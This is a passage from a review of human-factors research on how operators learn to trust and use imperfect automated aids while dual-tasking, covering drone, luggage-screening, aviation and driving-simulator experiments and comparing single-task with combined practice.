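In both experiments, people agreed with an aid more often when they had a second task, though not in every condition. People searching for insurgents agreed more with the aid that was 55% reliable, and three of the four groups of luggage screeners agreed more with "knife" calls. Their estimates of reliability did not rise to match. In the two auditory groups combined, agreement with "knife" calls rose from 69% to 71%, while the estimate of the aid's reliability for bags with a knife fell from 57% to 50%.

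Operators with a second task can reasonably accept more advice from an aid they judge to be just as reliable as before, because the second task makes checking harder and can also make them less sure of their own judgement. Distracted luggage screeners were slightly less confident when they agreed with the aid (2.35 on a five-point scale, against 2.45), and those with a visual task were also less confident when they disagreed with it (2.04 against 2.20).

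Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, argues from a review of earlier experiments that trust and dependence are too weakly correlated for either to serve as a measure of the other. In her own warehouse experiment, people used automation more when they trusted it more and were less confident in themselves. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In a second experiment, where participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, automation use differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment, perceived workload influenced use.

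Some researchers think that a heavier load raises trust itself. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites evidence that trust in automation increases with task difficulty, but leaves open whether this leads people to rely on automation too much. The luggage screeners' average trust scores do not support the idea that a heavier load generally raises trust.

Acceptance rates are therefore a poor measure of what operators have learned from different types of practice. Operators who practise with two tasks may accept more of the aid's advice than those who practise with one because they have less time to check it. To find out which group has the more accurate belief about the aid's reliability, a trainer has to ask both groups to estimate it, preferably under the same conditions.

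### Which steps have support

The first step is almost certain, because a person must know both the advice and the right answer to tell that the advice was wrong. Multiple resource theory supports the second step, but only for tasks that compete with the aided task. The radio task apparently took little attention, and the luggage results do not follow the order the theory predicts.

Neither experiment directly supports the third step, because the researchers didn't measure how many outcomes people registered. They could have paused the task occasionally to ask people whether the aid had been right on the previous trial, and on which kinds of trial it had gone wrong. Without that measure, an unchanged estimate could mean either that people registered just as many outcomes or that they missed some without much effect on their belief.

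The fourth step fits how students learned in the ship experiments, but those students had only one task. It is still an assumption that people who divide their attention learn in the same way but from fewer outcomes. The insurgent-search experiment found no effect of a second task on estimates, and the luggage experiment found a small effect whose direction depended on the task.

If the argument is right, single-task practice should help most when the block is short, the operator gets no feedback, the second task uses the same sense as the first, and the operator's starting belief is far from the truth. Drone observers who have to look away from the photos to steer meet at least one of these conditions. An operator whose starting belief is 74%, who sees a clear message after every trial and listens to a radio as the second task, would probably gain at most a few points of accuracy from it.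 A trainer would have to weigh that gain against the chance to practise both tasks together.

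## Learning about an aid during 100 dual-task trials

Researchers at the University of Michigan ran a series of drone experiments in which people used an aid for up to 100 trials while steering. The participants had almost no practice with the aid beforehand, so their behaviour shows how people adapt to an aid while dividing their attention between two tasks.

### The task, the scoring and the practice

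Each trial lasts ten seconds and begins on the steering display, where the participant must keep a drifting green circle over a cross-hair. The aid immediately indicates whether it has detected a threat. The participant can press a button to report a threat, either right away or after switching to the four photos, at most one of which shows a person. Only one display is visible at a time, and each switch takes half a second, so checking the photos and returning to steering adds one second to the time spent searching.

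Steering earns up to 10 points per trial and detection up to 5. A participant who correctly reports no threat gets all 5 points, and one who correctly reports a threat loses half a point for each second they took. Misses and false alarms earn nothing. After every trial, participants see their scores and whether their detection answer was right. Because there are only two possible answers, they can also work out whether the aid was right, even if they never opened the photos.

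Participants learned nothing about the aid from the 30 practice trials of steering alone, and only 8 more practice trials combined both tasks, so they had to learn about the aid mostly during the experiment.

In the version run by Du and colleagues, the 8 practice trials contained two each of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, so the aid was right half the time. The researchers told participants that the practice aid was only an illustration. The two aids in the experiment were 74% and 90% reliable, so anyone who judged them by the practice trials would have greatly underestimated their reliability at the start.

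### Fewer checks and better steering

In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students an aid that was right on 80 of 100 trials. Its "danger" calls were true 70% of the time and its "safe" calls 84% of the time, but nobody told the students this. The next table shows how often they followed the aid without opening the photos, and their average scores for each quarter of the experiment.

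| Trials | "Danger" followed unchecked | "Safe" followed unchecked | Steering score (of 250) | Detection score (of 125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 29% | 44% | 156 | 102 |
| 26–50 | 42% | 57% | 182 | 99 |
| 51–75 | 53% | 63% | 200 | 100 |
| 76–100 | 54% | 65% | 202 | 99 |

The students' total scores rose because their steering scores improved, while their detection scores hardly changed. Fewer checks probably explain about half of the improvement. The share of all calls that students followed without checking rose from about 40% to 62%. If they would otherwise have checked each of those extra calls, and each check lowered the steering score by 4 points (an estimate from a later experiment), checking less would have added about 0.9 of the 1.8 points they gained per trial. The rest presumably came from better steering or quicker checks.

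The rise in how often students followed the aid without checking it therefore doesn't show that they had come to think it more reliable. They may just have learned that checking took time away from the other task. Students' estimates of the aid's reliability would help to separate these explanations, but Du and colleagues collected such estimates without reporting them, and Schuler reports ratings of trust instead.

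The averages also don't show that most students were near one extreme or the other. In the last quarter, 16 of the 41 students followed more than 90% of "danger" calls without checking them, and 15 followed fewer than 10% that way. Schuler and Yang describe the second group as showing extreme disuse of the aid. But their measure counts only unchecked responses, so a student who opened the photos after every alarm and then agreed with it would also fall into this group.

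### Five aids with different alarms

Schuler's larger experiment recorded checking and ignoring separately. He divided 125 students among five aids, which encountered 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 threats per 100 trials. The opening example used the aids with 10 and 50 threats. The table lists all five aids in that order and compares the first and last quarters of the trials.

| "Danger" calls that were true | Followed unchecked | Ignored unchecked | Checked | "Safe" calls that were right | Followed unchecked |
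|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% | 96% | 47% → 66% |
| 33% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% | 92% | 42% → 62% |
| 46% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% | 87% | 17% → 33% |
| 57% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% | 82% | 45% → 61% |
| 67% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% | 75% | 29% → 40% |

People learned to treat good and bad alarms differently. Those with the worst alarms began ignoring them early, and the share they ignored rose from 8% in the first quarter to 31% in the second. In the first quarter they had met an average of 11 alarms, of which 2 were true. Schuler counted each person's four quarters as separate observations in his significance tests, so the tests overstate the certainty of his results. But in the last quarter people followed 6% of the worst alarms and 54% of the best, a gap far too large to be chance. A second task did not stop these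 people from learning which alarms were worth acting on, at least when they had feedback after every trial.

The group whose alarms were true 46% of the time checked the most. It checked "safe" calls as often as alarms, even though 87% of the "safe" calls were right. Schuler suggests that the aid's performance seemed ambiguous to this group and left them uncertain. Alternatively, the group may have happened to contain more cautious people. In the first quarter of the trials, 18 of its 25 members already checked nearly every alarm, compared with 9 to 11 in each of the other groups.

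Trust ratings showed no overall change across the quarters, but they moved in opposite directions in different groups. On a 100-point scale, trust fell from 55 to 47 in the group whose alarms were true 33% of the time and rose from 55 to 61 in the group with the best alarms. A test of overall change over time would miss this kind of learning.

### Why it can be best never to check

To estimate the cost of a check, Schuler compared steering scores on trials with and without one. Across 12,500 trials, the difference was 3.97 points. If a check guarantees a correct detection worth 5 points, it leaves a gain of 5 − 3.97 = 1.03 points. The alternatives, when a share p of alarms is true, are:

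- follow the alarm unchecked, which earns 5p on average;
- ignore it unchecked, which earns 5(1 − p).

If 67% of alarms are true, following an alarm earns 3.33 points, ignoring it earns 1.67 and checking it earns 1.03. If 46% are true, following earns 2.30, ignoring 2.70 and checking 1.03. Either following or ignoring always earns at least 2.5 points, so checking can be the best choice only if it loses fewer than 2.5 points. The best policy was therefore to follow every alarm if more than half were true and ignore them all otherwise. Every aid's "safe" calls were right more than half the time, so the best policy was to follow all of them.

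By this reasoning, an operator who never checks is not complacent, because the aid's errors here did not justify any checks. Du and colleagues use a different standard, by which an operator whose aid's silences are right 92% of the time should check the other 8%. But the operator doesn't know which 8% those are. Checking 8 of every 100 silences at random would reveal 0.64 missed threats on average. The operator would gain about 3 detection points and lose about 32 steering points.

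The figure of 3.97 may be too high. People chose when to check, and those who checked often may have been worse at steering. Checks were also more common early on, when everyone steered worse. However, Du and colleagues got a similar figure, 3.7, from a pilot study that compared people with themselves. The nine people they analysed averaged 8.8 steering points per trial when they only steered and 5.1 when they also searched the photos.

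Du and colleagues used that pilot to balance the two tasks, setting the detection score so that people would earn back about 3.7 points by searching. This works for someone who would earn nothing without searching. But someone who follows a 70% reliable aid already earns about 3.5 detection points per trial without searching, so searching can add only about 1.5 points.

The conclusion also depends on a miss costing no more than a false alarm. Checking a "safe" call pays when

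chance of a miss × (points for a hit + penalty for a miss) > cost of a check.

In the experiment, a "safe" call from the 70%-reliable aid had a 25% chance of being a miss, so a check was worth 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 points. If each miss also carried a 20-point penalty, a check would be worth 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 points, and the operator should check every "safe" call. An observer looking for people in danger might well be in that position.

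Imperfect aids also took up operators' attention in another study. In *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014), 65 students monitored engine gauges while doing two other tasks. One group had no alarm, and the others had alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of faults. Even the least reliable alarm improved monitoring, but the students who had it put more attention into monitoring, and their relative performance on one of the other tasks declined.

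Schuler also pooled earlier dual-task experiments and found that people switched from mostly checking to mostly following when about 70% of alarms, or about 60% of silences, were correct. These averages would be a poor rule for an operator, because the right point to switch depends on how much time and effort a check takes and on the consequences of an error.

### The move to all-or-nothing strategies

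Researchers call it an extreme response strategy when a person gives the same response to more than 90% of calls of a given kind. The next table shows how many people did this in Schuler's experiment with five aids.

| Strategy (people out of 125) | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Check nearly every "danger" call | 59 | 45 |
| Follow nearly every "danger" call unchecked | 9 | 20 |
| Ignore nearly every "danger" call unchecked | 0 | 9 |
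| Check nearly every "safe" call | 41 | 36 |
| Follow nearly every "safe" call unchecked | 12 | 45 |

For "danger" calls, the number of people with an all-or-nothing strategy rose only from 68 to 74. Mainly, people switched from checking everything to checking nothing. For "safe" calls, the number rose from 53 to 81, mostly because more people followed all of them. The nine people who ended up ignoring nearly every alarm were all in the two groups with the worst alarms, where ignoring them was the best policy.

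Some of these classifications are probably due to chance. In Schuler and Yang's experiment, each quarter of the trials contained only 7 or 8 "danger" calls on average, so following more than 90% meant following all of them. A student who followed each call with a probability of 80% would follow all of them about one time in five.

It is harder to explain why 45 people were still checking nearly every alarm at the end. Someone with the best alarms who checked all 60 instead of following them would lose about 138 points over the experiment, and that group averaged 1,034 points in total. They may not have noticed the loss, or they may not have minded it. Participants in Du and colleagues' experiment said that steering was fairly boring and that they preferred to look at the photos. A trainer could easily mistake a bored operator's constant checking for distrust of the alarms.

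Total scores don't show whether adopting the best policy helped. Schuler notes that the groups with 10 and 20 threats per 100 trials scored highest and came closest to the best strategies, but it was also easier to score points in their version of the task. With 10 threats per 100 trials, someone who never reported anything would earn 112.5 detection points per quarter, and the group averaged 111.8 in the last quarter.

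### Giving operators the figures

An operator who knows how often the aid's calls are correct doesn't have to work it out from experience. Du and colleagues gave each of 60 people one of three kinds of figure: the aid's predictive values, its overall reliability, or its hit and correct rejection rates. Each person did 50 trials with each of the two aids. The aids made no sound when they detected nothing, and the table shows how often people relied on this silence without checking.

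| Figures given | Silences followed, 74% aid | Silences followed, 90% aid | Total score per trial, 74% aid | Total score per trial, 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Overall reliability | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

The 74% aid was right 92% of the time when it stayed silent but only 54% of the time when it raised an alarm. Someone who knows only the overall figure of 74% will therefore underestimate how reliable its silences are and overestimate its alarms. However, people given the overall figure had about the same total scores as those given predictive values, and both groups scored higher than people given hit and correct rejection rates. The figures did not significantly affect how often people followed alarms.

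Experience did not quickly make up for being given the least useful figures, the aid's hit and correct rejection rates. Schuler reanalysed these data by comparing the first and second halves of each 50-trial block. Among the 20 people given these rates, the number who checked nearly every silence rose from 6 to 11 with the 74% aid and from 3 to 6 with the 90% aid. This change moved the group away from the best policy, even though they received feedback after every trial.

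In another experiment, Schuler compared people who were told an aid's predictive values with people who were not. The aid was the 70% reliable one from the opening example, with predictive values of 67% and 75%. One group of 26 students received these values as percentages, a second group of 26 received them as frequencies, and a third group of 26 received no figures. The third group's data came from the experiment with five aids.

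On average, dependence settled sooner in the two informed groups. They followed 56% to 57% of alarms unchecked in the third quarter, and this hardly changed in the fourth, while the uninformed group rose from 48% to 55%. But the figures had no statistically significant effect on how often people followed alarms or "safe" calls, and total scores did not differ significantly either. In the last quarter, scores averaged 276 without figures, 280 with percentages and 284 with frequencies, with a standard deviation of more than 40 points within each group.

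There are good reasons to expect little effect here. The uninformed students could learn the same facts from feedback. The two predictive values were also close to each other and to the overall reliability, so they gave people little reason to treat alarms and "safe" calls differently. The figures also didn't show what students lost by checking. All three groups were still checking at least 40% of alarms in the last quarter, although the best policy was to check none.

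Schuler reports that significantly more people in the frequency group followed nearly every "safe" call. But his test adds the counts from all four quarters, so it counts each person four times. In the last quarter alone, the counts were 10 of 26 with frequencies, 5 with percentages and 4 without figures. Chance would produce differences at least that large about one time in nine.

Frequencies have a clearer advantage when people have to calculate a predictive value themselves. Schuler describes a 1998 study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors four diagnostic problems. The doctors correctly worked out the chance of disease after a positive test in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given frequencies. Schuler's students didn't have to do this calculation, because both informed groups were given the predictive value.

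### What checking teaches when there is no feedback

Never checking works in these experiments because operators get feedback whether or not they check. Without that feedback, they would learn whether the aid was right mainly by looking at the photos. In the last quarter, the uninformed group checked 43% of alarms and 53% of "safe" calls. On average, 25 trials contained 15 alarms and 10 "safe" calls, so at those rates an operator would learn the truth on 0.43 × 15 + 0.53 × 10, or about 12, of the 25. At the first quarter's rates, it would have been about 17.

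Over all 100 trials, the average operator in this group would have learned the outcomes of about 57. For a 70% reliable aid, this modestly raises the standard error of the estimated reliability, from 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points. But few of these operators behaved like the average. In the last quarter, 7 of the 26 checked nearly every alarm and another 7 followed nearly every alarm unchecked. Without feedback, those who checked would keep learning about the alarms, but those who didn't would learn almost nothing more and could not tell if the aid became less reliable.

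An operator without feedback should therefore check some alarms even when each check loses more than it gains. Suppose the operator will meet 50 alarms, scored as in the experiment, and thinks it equally likely that two-thirds or one-third of them are true. Following every alarm would earn 125 points on average. If the operator checks the first 5 alarms, then follows or ignores the other 45 depending on whether most of the 5 were true, the average rises to 139. The 5 checks earn only about 5 points, but they identify the better policy 79% of the time. For the same reason, an operator who gets no feedback at work might do better to make such checks during practice, when a poor steering score does no harm.

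### Army aviators: stated trust and actual use

The Michigan researchers report trust and behaviour but no estimates of reliability, so it matters whether what people say about an aid matches how they use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested this with 17 US Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators handled four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications. Unlike an aid that only advises, the automation could take over any of these tasks, but the aviator still had to decide when to use it.

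The aviators could switch the automation on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general readiness to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in another on their trust in this automation.

People who were more inclined to trust automation in general also reported more trust in this system. But neither questionnaire predicted how much they used it, and they used it about equally at both levels of reliability. The task and their workload were better predictors. They switched the automation on themselves in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, but only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload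 higher.

This fits the drone experiments, where people's use of an aid depended partly on what else they had to do. It is weaker evidence that trust has no influence on use. Each aviator had only one score for general readiness to trust, and a study of 17 people has an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation only if it is about 0.6 or stronger, so a moderate link could easily have gone undetected.

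Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators used the automation similarly at 70% and 90% because they considered both levels good enough. The aviators may also not have noticed the difference, since they had about five minutes at a time with each version and three other tasks to attend to. Ranes and colleagues don't report whether trust ratings differed between the two levels, and they didn't ask the aviators how often they thought the automation was right.

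## When practising two tasks together works better

About half of the improvement among Schuler and Yang's drone students probably came from steering better or checking faster. They could hardly have learned to fit quick checks around their steering by working with the aid alone. The main argument against single-task practice is that people may have to do two tasks at once to learn how to combine them.

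People who practise two tasks together later combine them better than people who practise each one alone. Psychologists call this the dual-task practice advantage. Researchers usually measure it through the dual-task cost, which is how much slower or less accurate a person becomes at a task when a second one is added.

### Circles and tones

Schubert, Kübler and Strobach (2024), in *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice*, review 13 studies of such practice. In the group's usual pair of tasks, a participant presses one of three keys to show where a circle appears and says "one", "two" or "three" in response to a low, medium or high tone.

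A 2014 experiment by Strobach and colleagues compared three ways of practising a visual task and a tone task of this kind. Everyone did 465 trials of each task in each of five sessions, then a final session with the tasks both alone and together. The table shows how much adding the visual task slowed the tone task, relative to the group that practised the tasks separately.

| Type of practice | Dual-task cost in the tone task |
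|---|---|
| Each task in its own block | 100% |
| Both tasks at once | 21% |
| One task per trial, in random order | 29% |

All three groups were equally fast at the tone task on its own, so separate practice had taught that task just as well. But the participants who practised separately had not learned to do it immediately after the visual task.

The last group never practised two tasks at once, but its dual-task cost was nearly as low as that of the group that always did. These participants did not know which task would come next, so they had to be ready for both. A trainer could try something similar with drone observers by mixing aid trials and steering trials in random order. Observers could then give full attention to each of the aid's outcomes while learning to stay ready for the other task. It is uncertain whether this would work, because steering is continuous, while a tone task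 lasts about a second.

### Keeping two sets of rules ready

Schubert and colleagues explain the advantage by a bottleneck in choosing responses. People can see a circle and hear a tone at the same time, but on this account they can choose only one response at a time. Someone without dual-task practice therefore goes through four steps:

1. They bring the rules for the visual task to mind.
2. They choose a key.
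3. They bring the rules for the tone task to mind.
4. They choose a word.

Dual-task practice teaches people to keep both sets of rules ready from the start, which removes the third step. This explains why the benefit appears in the task that people do second, and why practice in random order works almost as well. People who practise the tasks separately learn to devote their whole working memory to one task, a habit they then have to break.

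The skill of coordinating two tasks partly carries over to new ones. In experiments by Liepelt and colleagues in 2011, performance dropped less when doing two tasks at once for people who had practised both together than for people who had practised each alone. Their drop was 69% as large when the visual task changed and 35% as large when the tone task changed. In a later study that changed both tasks, the only clear benefit was fewer errors. A trainer might therefore teach some of the coordination before the aid is available, using another pair of tasks, if they are similar in structure to the real ones.

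The advantage may also depend on how many rules people have to remember. In a 2018 study, Schubert and Strobach found it with six rules linking signals to responses, two for tones and four for pictures, but not with ten. Ruthruff and colleagues had found no advantage in 2006 with twelve rules. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people cannot keep so many rules ready at once.

That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the researchers who proposed the theory. At least one of the review's authors took part in 10 of the 13 studies. Only one of the other three, by Ruthruff and colleagues, compared dual-task with single-task practice, and it found no difference. The case for practising tasks together would be weaker if it rested on these studies alone.

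### A well-practised task can still suffer

Older experiments by other researchers suggest the same thing. Schneider and Detweiler (1987), in *The Role of Practice in Dual-Task Performance*, describe a 1958 experiment by Bahrick and Shelly. Participants responded to visual signals for 25 sessions. In sessions 3, 14 and 25 they also had a listening task. In the other 22 they responded only to the visual signals, 1,000 per session.

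In session 3, the listening task lowered visual performance by 15% in the group with the most consistent signals and by as much as 40% in a group with inconsistent ones. By session 14, the drop was about 8% for the most consistent signals and still about 40% for the least consistent. Single-task practice had protected the visual task to some extent when the signals were consistent, but ten more sessions of it before session 25 brought no further benefit.

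Schneider and Fisk found in 1984 that practice with both tasks could close such a gap. Their participants first practised searching for words from a category on its own, for 1,755 trials with consistent targets and 1,755 with inconsistent ones. When they first had to search for digits as well, category search got worse by 45% with consistent targets and 49% with inconsistent ones. Four more sessions of doing both tasks brought category search back to its single-task level with consistent targets, but it never recovered with inconsistent ones. Digit search remained worse in both cases.

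An imperfect aid may produce a similar contrast. Following every alarm could become nearly effortless because the response is always the same, whereas an operator who decides each time whether to check has no fixed response to learn and may continue to steer worse whenever they make that decision. Nobody in these experiments used an aid, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests another reason why many of the drone students settled on all-or-nothing strategies.

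Schneider and Detweiler also built a computer model of how people become skilled, and listed adjustments that occurred only when they trained it on two tasks together. These included dropping strategies that took too much effort and alternating between tasks. A drone observer could similarly stop checking every alarm, or wait until the marker is steady before opening the photos. Neither adjustment is useful when the photos are the only task.

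These experiments used far more practice than most trainers can offer. In 1980, Rieck, Ogden and Anderson gave participants just four three-minute trials, which involved only tracking a target, tracking it while crossing out digits, or a mix of the two. The amount of dual-task practice accounted for 28% to 35% of the variation in how well people later did two tasks at once, while single-task practice accounted for 2%. The later tasks were not the ones participants had practised, so the experiment tested general coordination. Schneider and Detweiler warn against drawing strong conclusions from so little practice.

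### Four tasks in a driving simulator

Most of these tasks are much simpler than real work. Digaeva (2024), in *Learning Multitasking in Applied Contexts*, tested the advantage at Brunel University London with 48 licensed drivers and four tasks:

- driving a simulated car through traffic without incurring penalties;
- keeping a running total of spoken sums;
- finding matching pairs of cards on a tablet;
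- reading out place names that appeared on a red background on two other screens, one of them behind the driver.

Each group of 16 had a first test, five training sessions and a final test. In training, one group always did the tasks separately, one always did all four at once, and one did half of its trials each way. The table shows the average errors when people did all four tasks together, before and after training.

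| Errors with all four tasks at once | Trained separately | Half and half | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving penalties | 22.4 → 17.7 | 25.3 → 7.9 | 27.7 → 10.4 |
| Wrong or missed sums, of 24 | 9.4 → 4.8 | 8.1 → 2.6 | 10.4 → 2.6 |
| Place-name errors, of 10 red screens | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.8 → 0.3 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Card pairs not found, of 28 | 26.1 → 24.3 | 26.0 → 21.9 | 26.5 → 20.9 |

Both groups that practised the tasks together ended up performing better on every measure than the group that practised them separately. They also needed less training time, because doing four tasks one after another takes longer than doing them at once. Training took about 5 hours for the separate group, 3 hours 45 minutes for the half-and-half group and 2 hours 30 minutes for the group that always combined the tasks.

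Digaeva concludes that always combining the tasks is the most effective method. That conclusion depends on her main measure, the fall in the dual-task cost (penalties when combining the tasks minus penalties when only driving), which can make real progress look like a decline. In the group that practised the tasks separately, penalties fell from 22.0 to 10.5 when they only drove and from 22.4 to 17.7 when they combined the tasks. Their dual-task cost still rose from 0.4 to 7.2, because they had improved more at driving alone.

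A trainer will care more about how well people do the whole job at the end. At that point, the half-and-half group had the fewest driving penalties. On the other measures, it scored close to the group that always combined the tasks. That group had also started with the worst score on all four measures, so it had the most room to improve.

The comparison with separate practice is more convincing, though not conclusive. With 16 people per group, some of the gaps could be due to chance. In the final driving test, for example, the half-and-half group differed significantly from the separate group, but the group that always combined the tasks did not (p = 0.15). Also, 23 of the 71 people recruited did not finish. If people who found the combined training too hard were more likely to leave, the results would overstate its benefit.

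All the participants already knew how to drive, so even those who always combined the tasks in training had learned the main task beforehand. The experiment therefore does not show that complete beginners should start by practising the tasks together.

### Training by parts and by priorities

Trainers face the same choice in any job with several components. In part-task training people practise some of the components, and in whole-task training they practise the full job. Schneider and Detweiler describe two early rules for choosing between them. Naylor and his colleagues held that the more complex a closely organised task is, the more people gain from practising it whole, while loosely organised tasks are better learned in parts. Annett and Kay recommended nearly the reverse, training the parts separately when they depend on each other.

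Stammers tested these rules in four experiments on control-panel procedures and lists of operating instructions. He found a slight advantage for whole-task training and advised trainers to test their own case. His results provide little evidence about using an aid while steering because, as Schneider and Detweiler point out, he did not settle the question for tasks that people do at the same time.

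Trainees can also practise the whole job while the trainer changes which part has priority. Gopher, Weil and Siegel introduced this method, called emphasis-shift training, in 1989 with a complex video game. A drone observer might give priority to the photos for one block and to steering for the next, and so learn how much steering suffers when they check more often. Emphasising the photos might also help them notice the aid's errors while still doing both tasks. Gopher and his colleagues found that people trained this way did better than people who had to find their own strategies.

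Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues, in *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, tried the approach on simulated process control. Forty students learned to run a spacecraft's life-support system. They had to keep five quantities, such as oxygen and temperature, within limits and diagnose faults. One group repeated set procedures. A second had emphasis-shift training. A third had emphasis-shift training plus pauses in which the simulation froze and the trainer asked what was happening and what to do next. The researchers tested everyone straight after training, and again two and six weeks later.

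Overall, the groups did not differ significantly in controlling the system or diagnosing faults. The students who had repeated set procedures did relatively better with faults they had practised, and those who had also had the pauses did relatively better with new ones. Some of this evidence is weak, because the researchers accepted p-values of up to 0.10. When new faults occurred six weeks after training, the system was outside its limits 17.5% of the time in the group that had repeated procedures and about 15.5% of the time in the other two.

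This was a weak test of dividing attention, because when the trainer emphasised one main task, the students did only that task. They alternated between parts, whereas Gopher's trainees did everything at once. The students who repeated procedures also practised more, working through each fault five times while the others did so three times. Pausing to ask questions did not improve students' awareness of the system's state in the later tests, so a trainer shouldn't assume that it will make operators notice more afterwards.

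### What people learn while distracted

An estimate of an aid's reliability is a belief about a probability, and psychologists have studied how people learn probabilities while distracted. In the weather prediction task, participants see cards with different shapes and predict rain or sunshine. Each card is followed by rain only some of the time, and participants learn the odds from feedback.

Foerde, Knowlton and Poldrack (2006), in *Modulation of competing memory systems by distraction*, had people do some of this learning while counting tones. Counting did not make their predictions less accurate, but they showed less knowledge of the task when asked about it directly. In brain scans, accuracy after undistracted learning correlated with activity in the medial temporal lobe, which supports memories that people can put into words, while accuracy after distracted learning correlated with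 activity in the striatum, which supports habits.

In 2007, however, the same three researchers reported that a second task did make predictions worse while people were doing it, although they still learned. It again reduced what people could report about the cards. In the same year, Newell, Lagnado and Shanks found in *Challenging the role of implicit processes in probabilistic category learning* that a second task harmed performance on the version of the card task that was supposed to rely on habit. In another experiment, their participants had accurate insight into what they had learned on that version. A second task can therefore reduce what people can report, and it may also harm their performance. The evidence for two separate kinds of learning is disputed.

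If reliability works in the same way, an operator who has practised with two tasks might follow good alarms and ignore bad ones without being able to give a sensible estimate of the aid's reliability as a percentage. Schuler's students learned to treat good and bad alarms differently while steering, but he did not ask them how reliable they thought the aid was. A trainer who judged such students only by their estimates could underrate what they had learned.

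Being able to state the figure still matters when conditions change. If an observer moves to a place where threats are much rarer, a far smaller share of alarms will be true. An observer who knows what share of harmless scenes sets off the aid might expect this, but one who has only a habit of following alarms must see the habit fail before changing it. Operators also need to put their beliefs into words to warn a colleague or report that an aid has got worse.

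### Knowing the aid and using it

Much of the dispute over practice arises because single-task and dual-task practice have different aims. Single-task practice is meant to teach operators how reliable the aid is, while dual-task practice is meant to teach them to use it when they are busy. If researchers measure only operators' estimates of reliability, they can miss the benefit of practising both tasks. They can also miss operators' mistaken beliefs about the aid if they measure only performance.

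The drone scoring gives a rough idea of what each is worth. Under this scoring, observers should follow every alarm if more than half are true. With the 70% reliable aid, an observer who thinks that 55% of alarms are true will therefore do just as well as one who knows that 67% are. An observer who thinks that fewer than half are true and ignores the alarms will lose about 1.7 points per alarm, or 1 point per trial.

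Suppose observers practise for 25 trials with 15 alarms, then judge the aid by whether most of the alarms they registered were true. The next table shows how often they would draw the wrong conclusion by chance.

| Alarm outcomes registered | Chance of concluding that most alarms are false | Average loss per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (full attention) | 9% | 0.09 points |
| 7 (about half missed) | 17% | 0.17 points |

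Full attention would save less than 0.1 points per trial. Between the first and last quarters of Schuler and Yang's experiment, students gained about 0.9 points per trial from better steering or faster checks. A short practice block would not produce all of that gain, and some may have come from getting better at steering alone. Even so, when the choice is this simple, learning to do both tasks together is probably worth more than a more precise estimate of the aid's reliability.

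The balance changes when errors carry a large penalty. With a 20-point penalty for each missed threat, checking the aid's "safe" calls is worthwhile if more than about 16% of them are wrong, and 25% are. An observer who believed the figure was 10% would check none of them and lose about 2.3 points per "safe" call, or 0.9 per trial. That loss would be as large as the students' entire gain from learning to coordinate.

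### One task first, then two

A trainer could try to get both benefits by having operators practise with the aid alone before adding the second task. Many people would choose a similar approach. In *Learning everyday multitasking activities*, Digaeva, Bishop and Szameitat (2024) surveyed people about skills such as driving and found that they had mostly learned them through a mixture of separate and combined practice. The researchers suggest that people like to learn the parts of a complex activity before combining them.

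An online experiment in Digaeva's thesis gives some indirect evidence for practising two tasks together, although people's preferences don't show that the method works. Participants identified tones and numbers over three training sessions. About 20 always did both tasks together, while 64 could choose before every two blocks whether to do the tasks separately, together or one block each way. Those who could choose did both tasks together in 59% of their blocks.

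The dual-task cost fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Some separate practice therefore did no obvious harm, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of this size. Among those who could choose, people who combined the tasks more often improved more at combining them, and the most improved had all combined them in at least 43% of blocks. The combined practice may not have caused this improvement, because people chose according to how well they were doing. On average, those who continued with both tasks had just made errors on 18% of trials, compared with 27% for those who went back to separate practice.

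Some experiments with automated aids have used a staged order, with one task before two, but have not tested it. Sanchez gave everyone five minutes with the deer alarm alone before an hour with two tasks. Nobody had a different schedule, so his results cannot show whether those five minutes improved people's estimates or their later performance. The evidence for the staged order is therefore indirect. It consists of an untested argument about learning reliability and findings on coordination from tasks without an aid.

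Starting with the aided task alone also has a drawback. With no steering to do, an observer can sensibly check every call by opening the photos, but the same habit interferes with steering once that begins. Many of Schuler's students never gave up the habit, even though they had not had a long period of checking without steering beforehand. A trainer could limit the problem by keeping the first stage short, or by telling observers from the start how much checking will interfere with their steering.

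A short first stage should also provide much of the benefit to the operator's belief. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first 20 outcomes the operator registers remove 88% of the starting belief's weight, and the next 20 remove only another 11%. The second stage can still undo some of this benefit, so an end-of-block tally would be useful there.

The second stage probably needs to be longer than the first. Schneider and Fisk's participants had already practised the tasks separately for thousands of trials, but they still needed four sessions with both tasks to get back to their earlier level on the consistent search. Eight combined trials at the end of training, as in the drone experiments, would let an operator discover that the tasks interfere but leave little time to learn how to manage the interference.

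## Longer training in simulated work: process control, drone crews and automated cars

In most of the experiments with aids so far, people had a few minutes of practice and a task with one or two parts. Some researchers have instead trained people for hours in simulators where the operator also has to find faults, repair them and keep records.

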